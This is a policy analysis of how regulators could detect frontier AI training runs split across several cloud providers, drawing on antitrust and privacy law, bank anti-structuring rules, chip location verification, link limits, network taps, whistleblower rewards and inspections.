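When competitors exchange information, American courts usually decide whether it violates antitrust law by asking whether the exchange does more harm than good to competition. Customers' names and purchase amounts are among the most sensitive facts, because competitors could use them to divide up the market or keep prices high. In the running example, a competitor who saw a record of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days could work out that this customer rents about 11,600 H100s, a contract worth roughly $56 million.

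Companies have little official guidance on such exchanges. The US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments by April on what should replace them. As of July, they were still working on new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

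According to Just Security's mid-2026 article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, have discussed how to identify distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers. They have not discussed how to counter it, because they fear breaking antitrust law. Cloud companies would probably be just as cautious about exchanging customer lists.

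The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months. The delay is a serious problem for engineers who need to warn another company about an attack, but it matters much less for a clearing house, which would take months to set up anyway. The greater weakness is that the letter doesn't stop private parties from suing or protect companies from claims under state law.

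In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One said industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Exchanging compute records should be easier to defend than the agreements the panel considered, because no one agrees to produce or sell less.

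A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks without violating antitrust law, if they did so in good faith and only for that purpose. One of these risks is that a company under the control of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea trains AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security, including through hidden development meant to "evade detection or verification". This description fits a coordinated run by such a company quite well. The bill would not cover an American developer who splits a run to avoid a reporting rule, unless the model poses another listed risk, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

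To rely on the protection in a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove their purpose. Each recipient would need internal controls on how it used the information. The companies could share FLOP totals but not prices, costs or invoices. The bill also doesn't change privacy law, contracts or trade secret protections, and it doesn't require anyone to share anything.

The bill's prospects are uncertain because it also protects agreements to delay AI development. In September, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration was hostile to a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A bill that protected only information sharing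 might meet less resistance.

Such a law has a precedent. The US agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, but companies remained nervous until Congress put the protection into law in 2015. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November, in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, that the 2015 law's protections run only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them. A clearing house that had to keep records for 18 months would need longer-lasting protection.

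EU competition law also restricts exchanges of sensitive information between competitors. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation, the Commission suggests using an independent trustee, which is essentially a clearing house.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Cloud contracts usually require the provider to keep a customer's information confidential unless the law requires disclosure. A provider would therefore rarely break its contracts by making reports that a government required, but it would need the customer's permission to share the information with a voluntary clearing house.

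A record of when and how intensively a company trains its models may also be a trade secret, if the company tries to keep it secret and benefits from the secrecy. US law protects individuals who confidentially tell an official about a suspected violation, which helps a worried employee more than the provider. Federal officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime, so customers have some protection once the government has the records.

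For large orders, one contract clause could deal with the Stored Communications Act, confidentiality and trade secrets together. The customer would agree that the provider may send a fixed list of facts to a named body for a stated purpose. The clause wouldn't resolve antitrust concerns, because antitrust law also protects other buyers, who haven't signed it.

### Who can order a provider to report

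Providers can decline to join voluntary schemes, so an overseer will probably want a law that requires them to take part. The revoked 2023 order relied on two older laws. To require reports from American AI companies, it used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. The Act applies even when no foreign customer is involved, so a future president could try to use it again. But Congress has to renew most of it every few years, and critics doubted that a law about industrial production should support permanent reporting on AI.

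The order used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as the legal basis for reports on foreign cloud customers, according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). The act gives the president special powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency, in this case one about cyberattacks. Because it requires a foreign connection, it offers no basis for reports on American developers who rent from American providers.

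Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) based its proposed rules for foreign cloud customers on two executive orders, both issued under the same emergency law. Trump (2021) ordered identity checks on these customers, and Biden's later order added a duty to report training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025 but left his own in place. Commerce could therefore still finish the identity checks, but it would need a new order to require reports of training runs.

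In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF supported the aim of keeping cybercriminals off American clouds but called the proposed measures ineffective.

Export-control law is now the most active source of authority, but it also depends on a foreign connection. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that US officials can attach conditions when American chips go to data centres abroad. They have few ways to control chips inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The November 2026 rule on rented chips relies on the authority over chips abroad. Officials could in principle make reports on individual jobs a condition of the licences for exporting those chips.

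If it became law, the Remote Access Security Act would treat remote use of chips as an export, even when the chips are in the United States. Officials could then require American providers to verify foreign customers. Export law would still not cover a US developer who splits a run between three American providers, so Congress would need to pass a different kind of law for that case.

The EU's AI Act has no such limit on nationality, but it places the relevant duties on the developer, so a cloud company that trains no model does not have to report its customers' compute under the Act. The Commission may demand information from the company that made a general-purpose model, but not from the cloud company that rented out the chips. For certain "high-risk" AI systems, suppliers of tools and services must agree to help the developer comply, but they report nothing to the authorities.

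The Commission could ask a developer for its invoices from every cloud company it used and compare them with the reported total. This would catch honest mistakes, but a developer hiding some accounts would leave out the invoices for them. To get the records directly from the providers, the EU would have to amend the Act. The Commission can adjust the threshold on its own, but it can't use that power to create duties for another kind of company.

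### Providers in other countries

A government can punish a company that has offices, assets or customers within its reach, but a provider with none of these can ignore a demand for records. If a provider operates in two countries, one may order it to hand over records that the other forbids it to disclose. Congress acknowledged this conflict in 2018, in findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, and proposed international agreements to resolve it.

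The United States has since made such agreements with Britain and Australia. Police in one country can send orders directly to a provider in the other. Each order must concern a serious crime and name a specific person, account or other identifier, so an order for monthly reports on all large customers would not qualify.

The Stored Communications Act defines a government entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, which leaves a gap for foreign bodies. An American provider may therefore be free to send a customer's FLOP total to the European Commission, even though it can't volunteer the same number to the US Commerce Department.

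Tax authorities have solved a similar problem in two ways. In 2010 the United States began threatening to withhold 30% of certain payments to foreign banks that refused to report accounts held by Americans. Such reporting conflicted with privacy law in many countries, so their governments made agreements under which most banks report to their own tax office, which passes the data on. More than 100 countries have since adopted a common standard for exchanging account data in this way, without relying on American pressure.

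The same arrangement would suit compute. Suppose the three providers in the running example are in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Each reports 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to its own government, and no one sees the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ until the governments exchange these figures. The United States has some leverage because it can make access to advanced chips conditional on cooperation. But Tan warns that such demands would cost host countries revenue and could push their data centres towards Chinese chips.

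### How banks deal with structuring

Banking law offers the most complete model for dealing with split transactions. It has four parts that work together.

The first is a fixed threshold. An American bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000. If it knows that one person has made several transactions on the same day, it must add them together.

The second is the ban on structuring. Suppose someone with $36,000 in cash deposits $9,000 at each of four banks. None of the banks has to file a report. But the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure transactions "with one or more" financial institutions to evade the reports. It is also a crime to try to do this, to help someone else do it, or to cause a bank to file a false report. These acts are crimes even if the money is legal. The maximum sentence is normally five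 years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another US law or moves more than $100,000 in a year as part of a pattern of illegal activity.

Proving the purpose can be difficult. In the best-known case, Waldemar Ratzlaf wanted to pay off $100,000 of casino debt in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew it was illegal to split the payment this way. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now only have to show that the person meant to avoid the report.

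The third part is the suspicious-activity report. A bank must file one with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, for transactions that look like crime or structuring, generally if they involve at least $5,000. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Terrorist/Anti-Money Laundering Information-Sharing by Financial Institutions under FINCEN's Regulations* notes that the bank may not reveal the report's contents or existence, except to the proper authorities.

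The fourth part lets banks share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act (2001) protects them from liability when they do. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) explains that participation is voluntary, but both banks must register, and the sender must take reasonable steps to check that the recipient has registered. The banks may exchange personal details in any format and in real time without telling the suspect, who doesn't need to be the recipient's customer. They may not disclose suspicious-activity reports unless they are preparing one jointly.

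The examples the U.S. Department of the Treasury gave in June 2026 would be just as useful for compute. They include internet addresses, logins from distant places, and several accounts with the same or similar identifying information. But cloud companies can't join, because only the kinds of financial business on an official list are eligible.

| Part of the banking system | Nearest equivalent for rented compute |
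|---|---|
| Banks report large transactions | No general duty on providers |
| Ban on structuring | A general ban on evasion in US export rules |
| Banks report suspicious activity | No general duty on providers |
| Legal protection for sharing between banks | US law lets providers share records, but without protection from lawsuits |

None of the laws on AI models described above makes it a separate offence to split a run. The export rules come closest, because they forbid any action taken with intent to evade them. If a Chinese developer rented chips from four operators to keep each one below the November threshold, US officials could argue that it broke this rule, even if the four sites don't count as "linked". The argument is untested for rented compute.

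### What carries over from banking

The ban on structuring would apply well to AI training. A law could forbid anyone to split a training run, whether within one provider or among several, in order to avoid a report, or to help someone else do so. Developers who use several sites to get enough electricity would be safe from prosecution, especially if they reported the total. Providers would also have a reason to question their customers, since a provider that knowingly helped someone avoid a report could be prosecuted.

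A structuring offence would add less where the law already counts the whole model. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer who splits a run and doesn't report it has already broken the rules once the total passes the threshold, so the offence would mainly let the authorities act earlier and punish those who helped. It would add more alongside a reporting duty on providers, because splitting a run can then prevent a report they would otherwise have to file.

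The legal protection for banks that share information is harder to copy. A bank shares information because it suspects a crime, and in most cases splitting a training run is not yet a crime. Congress would have to create the offence or define another reason for sharing. It should also write the protection into the law. Section 314(b) doesn't mention fraud, so banks were unsure for years whether it covered suspected fraud. FinCEN now says it does, but American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* points out that a later administration could rewrite this guidance.

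Training jobs also can't be added up as simply as bank deposits. Four deposits of $9,000 total $36,000 whatever the customer does with the money, but four training jobs may be unrelated, so a provider would need evidence of a connection before it could reasonably suspect structuring.

Providers would have an advantage over banks because far fewer customers are involved. American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year, too many for officials to investigate properly. If the reporting threshold were high enough, a compute scheme might produce a few thousand a year, which a small team could read in full.

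### The surveillance objection

Critics of financial surveillance can point to how the system has expanded. Congress passed section 314(b) a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to help find terrorists and money launderers. When FinCEN loosened its guidance in 2020, CoinDesk (2020) reported that the new guidance put no limits on sharing personally identifiable information, and that privacy advocates were already uneasy about the "honeypot" of personal data in the suspicious-activity database. In 2026 FinCEN confirmed that the section's protection extended to suspected fraud. Each step had a sensible purpose, but together they made an anti-terrorism measure much broader. A register of AI training could expand in the same way, from the few largest runs to any use of computing that a government dislikes.

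Secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct. A person whose bank has reported them may lose their account without learning why. If cloud providers shared warnings about customers with the same secrecy, a start-up might find that nobody would rent it chips, and it would have no chance to explain that its jobs were unrelated. Methods that match traffic are likely to produce some false links, and a young company could fail before anyone discovered the error.

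The records would also interest intelligence agencies. US surveillance law allows the government to collect information from cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan counts this as a possible benefit of letting Chinese companies use American clouds. Foreign customers would see this access as a threat. The developers most determined to hide could use shell companies, so the intrusion would fall mostly on honest customers.

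The privacy objection is much stronger against traffic logs than against compute totals. A yearly FLOP figure for a company that rents thousands of chips reveals little about any person. But even encrypted traffic can reveal which AI model people use and what kinds of questions they ask, so a provider that kept detailed traffic records for every customer could expose people who have nothing to do with training.

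Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme can focus on the few customers at the frontier and use only high-level information that providers mostly already have. Making these limits legally binding would answer much of the objection. Providers could routinely report only identities, totals and dates for customers above the floor, and a judge could decide when officials may see traffic. The law could also ban other uses of the data, require outside audits, and give customers a way to challenge a match. Cryptographic matching would mean fewer people see the totals.

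Some of these safeguards make detection harder. Deleting records after a month would protect customers, but it would destroy evidence of jobs that run one after another. If no developer will wait more than 18 months for a model, there is little reason to keep records much longer than that. Telling customers about an investigation lets them correct mistakes, but it gives guilty ones time to delete their checkpoints. The Data Act's approach seems reasonable, since it allows investigators to delay telling the customer for as long as law enforcement needs.

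The scheme could also expand without anyone deciding that it should. If the cost of computing fell by three-quarters, a customer could reach the floor of 10²⁴ FLOP for about $350,000 instead of $1.4 million, and many more companies would be on the register. A law could require the legislature to review the floor every two years, with the scheme expiring if it did not.

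## What chip tracking, link limits and inspections add

Some providers may never share their records, and laws that force them to could take years to pass. An overseer can also use tools that don't depend on those records, such as software that reports where a chip is, limits on cable speed, or rewards for people who report a hidden run. For coordinated runs, these tools are useful only if they can show that machines in different places are working on one model.

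### Measuring where a chip is

Most proposals for tracking chips rely on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. The chip is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely take a straight route. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have shown the method working on H100s.

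In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) compared several ways to locate chips and found the method that uses landmark servers the most promising. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they expected it to need several dozen of these servers and to cost less than $1 million over several years.

The result is accurate enough to identify a country. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even at 20 miles, an overseer can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart, and the method doesn't show who is using the chip.

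Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key, and another device could then answer location checks in the chip's place. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

One variant of location verification can show that machines are in the same place, but not that they share a training run. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check whether their neighbours are still there, so that nobody can move one unnoticed. Those neighbours could be working for different customers, and the machines that share a training run with them could be on another continent.

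### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's requirement of 30 November 2026 makes location checks compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software had been optional until then. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It already monitors at least 100,000 GPUs, about three times as many as the twelve-job run would use.

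Nvidia hasn't said how many of its chips are in use, so it is unclear what share the tool covers. Voltgrid News points out that the company also gave no start date or list of chip models, and didn't explain what happens to operators that refuse.

The software is a small program on each machine that takes readings and changes nothing. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists everything it collects, including:

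- the serial number of each chip and the network addresses of the machine
- power draw, temperature and memory in use
- how busy the tensor cores are, the parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic in training
- how many bytes each chip sends and receives over its fast links to other chips and its connection to the rest of the machine

None of the listed items identifies the outside machines with which a chip exchanges data.

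The program sends its readings to an Nvidia-run service that also estimates the chips' locations from signal delay. Operators can view their chips by "compute zone", a group of machines at one location. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the identity and location records feed into audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

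Suppose all three providers in the running example are foreign neoclouds that use the tool. It correctly reports about 35,000 H100s, all in the buildings where they should be, but the location records don't link the twelve jobs. A compute zone groups machines by place, and a coordinated run can include machines from any number of zones.

The other readings might reveal more, because they would show whether the chips in the twelve jobs paused together. Nvidia's service receives readings from machines at many companies, so in principle it could compare them, which no single provider can do. Nvidia has not announced any such comparison. The only pooling it describes is of anonymous fault data, which it uses to predict when equipment will fail.

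Such a comparison would also have gaps. The new requirement doesn't apply to American providers, and a run in which each copy trains at its own speed might have no shared pauses. On a bare-metal machine, the customer controls the operating system on which the program runs. The tool can check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its settings, but Nvidia supports this only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the H100s in the example would send readings without that check.

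### Registers of chips

A chip register would record who has each advanced chip from the factory until someone scraps it. This is feasible partly because few plants can make such chips. In 2023, there were fewer than two dozen worldwide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a register as possible in the near term and notes that governments can already look for smuggling in customs data.

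*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because distributed training lets many data centres work as one. If a developer buys 35,000 H100s and spreads them over twelve buildings, a register still lists them all under the developer's name, so the overseer knows the developer's maximum computing power wherever the chips are. Rahman adds that a distributed run is less efficient than a run in one cluster, so it needs more chips, which are harder to keep off the register.

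But if the developer rents the chips, the register lists the three providers as owners, not the developer. The law could require providers to register large rentals as transfers. The register would then contain much the same information as customer checks, and the developer could evade it in the same way, by using shell companies.

The register also misses chips that companies bought before it began. A developer can use different types of chip in one run, so Rahman expects that someone could combine older, unregistered chips with registered ones and pass a compute threshold without the regulator noticing.

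### Licences that expire

An operating licence would be a digital permission that a chip needs to keep working normally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Another design gives the chip an allowance that shrinks with each authorised calculation. This design uses up to 10,000 small security circuits per chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. That adds up to at most about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

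Allowances would let a regulator count computation without relying on the providers. Each H100 in the twelve-job run does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so 35,000 allowances of that size would add up to the full 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the regulator's records would also include the allowances for every other customer's chips. To add up the right ones, it would have to ask developers which run each chip was for, and a developer who wanted to hide the total could name twelve separate runs.

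No chip has these features yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then four more years before enough chips have them. Many countries would also object to a foreign government being able to switch off their chips, and in August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips should never have "kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require location checks, avoids this dispute. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting it as requiring a kill switch.

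### Slowing the links

Limits on the links between chips are meant to prevent coordinated runs, so the overseer wouldn't need to detect any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text that a finished model exchanges with its users but not the updates that copies of a model exchange in training. The report describes this approach as especially promising because it would need only small changes to existing technology and inspectors wouldn't have to see the customer's code.

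The idea depends on how little data text takes up. Suppose each of the 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. The whole group then sends about half a megabyte a second. The table compares this with training a 72-billion-parameter model, using the figures for Covenant-72B:

| What the group sends | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Text for users | 4 megabits per second |
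| Updates after every training step | 29 gigabits per second |
| Compressed updates after every 30 steps | 13 megabits per second |

Ordinary training needs about 7,000 times as much bandwidth as a service, so a regulator could set the limit almost anywhere between the two. Low-communication training needs only about three times as much. A limit in that range would be hard to set, because a busy service might need more than 4 megabits per second and a developer willing to train more slowly could use less than 13.

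Incoming data leaves a little more room to set a limit. A Covenant participant downloaded an average of 250 megabits per second. If users send ten times as much text as they receive, for example because they ask about long documents, the 128 chips take in about 40 megabits per second, roughly a sixth as much. That gap would disappear if users sent video.

Governments have discussed much looser limits than this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions an idea in a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comments that would have kept communication outside an approved group of chips below 1 gigabyte per second. That equals 8 gigabits per second, too slow for exchanging updates after every step but about 600 times Covenant's average sending rate.

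The same paper quotes Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed ways for governments to pause AI training worldwide. They call the long-term usefulness of link limits "increasingly questionable" because distributed training is improving quickly. The numbers above are consistent with their judgement. The paper rates limits built into chips as speculative, and reports finding no analysis of which speed would stop the largest training runs while allowing other legitimate work.

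Group size may matter more than link speed. At 40% of their top speed, 128 H100s do about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, so the twelve-job run would need more than 270 groups. No published run has used close to that many copies of a large model. Small groups would therefore be a real obstacle for now, even with fast enough links. They would also hinder honest developers, who would need permission to connect more chips.

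### Devices on the cables

An overseer could also attach a device to the cables to copy the data that chips send each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such "network taps" among six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's large-scale use of AI chips. A secure computer would check whether the copied data matches the work that the operator declared, while keeping the models and data secret. Both sides would inspect the equipment beforehand.

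Of the technical tools in this section, network taps come closest to showing directly that machines are working together. If an operator declared a training run independent and the tap recorded updates arriving from elsewhere, the declaration would be false. Taps at two sites could also record fingerprints of everything that enters and leaves. If an update left one site and arrived unchanged at the other, the matching fingerprints would connect the sites, even if the update passed through a storage company on the way. Baker and colleagues don't describe this comparison, and it would fail if the developer's software encrypted the same update differently for each site before it reached the tap.

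Such devices are still at an early stage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues consider both the device and the method for analysing its data unsolved problems, and they expect the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware around the chips. They also want small computing clusters that both sides can guard, so that neither has to trust the other's machines.

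A tap detects traffic only on the cables it is attached to. It can show that a known data centre receives updates from somewhere, but inspectors would still have to find the site sending them. Monitoring the public internet instead looks unpromising. Rahman estimates that small sites of up to 16 H100s could together exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic each. That is below the average American household's upload speed of 57 megabits per second.

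### Spending, witnesses and visits

Some evidence of a coordinated run doesn't come from machines at all. Rahman rates six countermeasures against developers who train a model across many small, unregistered sites:

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other private groups | Against governments | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
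| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for insiders | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are the author's untested judgements. They apply to hidden hardware that the developer owns, and some change when the developer rents from ordinary cloud companies.

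*Financial records* work in both cases. In Rahman's model, the hardware for a secret run the size of the largest Llama 3 model costs roughly $441 million, which a private company would find hard to spend without leaving records. A developer who rents spends less, but all the payments come from one source. In the twelve-job example, each of the three providers sees only its own $56 million contract. An auditor with access to the developer's accounts would see all three, worth about $170 million, without the providers' records.

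The accounts would show how much the developer bought but not whether it trained one model or twelve. An auditor also needs a reason to investigate. Rahman proposes auditing organisations that officials already suspect, much as investigators look into suspected structuring at banks.

*Insiders* can say directly whether the jobs belong together. An engineer who starts twelve jobs and watches them exchange updates knows that they are one run. Most countries could reward and protect insiders who report this without any new technology. Rahman bases this idea on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by spring 2026, would create similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. It wouldn't cover unreported training runs, so Rahman proposes a parallel programme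 for those.

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. Some engineers at leading AI companies earn more than that in a year, and they would risk their careers by reporting a violation. A law that relied on insiders would need larger fines or a separate fund for rewards.

Rahman argues that splitting a run over more sites makes a leak more likely, because people have to buy, install and repair the machines at each one. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If each person who knows about the run has a 1% chance of reporting it, and they all decide independently, the chance of at least one report is:

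1 − 0.99ⁿ

Here n is the number of people. With 20 people the chance is 18%, and with 300 it is 95%. In practice, a developer would choose loyal people, and many technicians wouldn't know what the machines were for.

This argument is much weaker for rented chips. Each provider's staff maintain its machines and have no reason to know that another company's machines belong to the same run. The developer may need only one small team, whether it rents from one provider or three. Splitting a run across providers therefore adds almost no witnesses, although the developer's own team knows about the whole run.

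Insiders are also less useful against governments. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of insiders depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. Rahman adds that one country's programme can't easily reach people who work for another country's government. Interviews with staff are also limited, because some people lie well.

*Short-notice inspections* of one suspected site can produce evidence about others. The software on a machine needs an address to send its updates to, so an inspector who examines it may find the addresses of the other sites or of the storage they share. Rahman recommends visiting all the suspected sites at the same time, because training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some sites.

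The precedent is nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia agreed to allow up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need almost 12 years to visit each of the 209 providers in the SemiAnalysis survey once. Inspections are therefore better for following up a tip from an insider or an auditor than for searching at random.

### A limit on memory

The memory limit is meant to make small unregistered sites less useful. The proposed international agreement requires registration for sites with more computing power than 16 H100s. A site could stay below that threshold and still have a lot of memory, because some older chips have more memory relative to their speed. Fifty Nvidia A100s, for example, are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280.

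Memory determines how large a model a site can train on its own, because the site normally holds a complete copy. Rahman therefore proposes that any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes should also have to register. In the model behind the proposal, this has three effects on someone who tries to stay unregistered:

- The largest model that fits at one site falls from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.
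- Reaching the same quality takes about five times as many sites.
- A secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly 50% more.

These numbers are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's earlier summary of the same work, gives a larger effect, with costs nearly doubling for frontier models.

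A 50% increase in cost wouldn't stop a determined, well-funded developer. The fivefold increase in sites matters more, because each additional site needs space, power and staff, any of which could reveal the run. The limit would create little extra work for most owners of new equipment. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips already exceeds the limit on computing power, so its owner would have to register it anyway.

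The memory limit does not address the twelve-job run, which uses large commercial data centres that would already be on the register under such an agreement. Inspectors would know about every cluster but would still have to find out that the clusters were training the same model.
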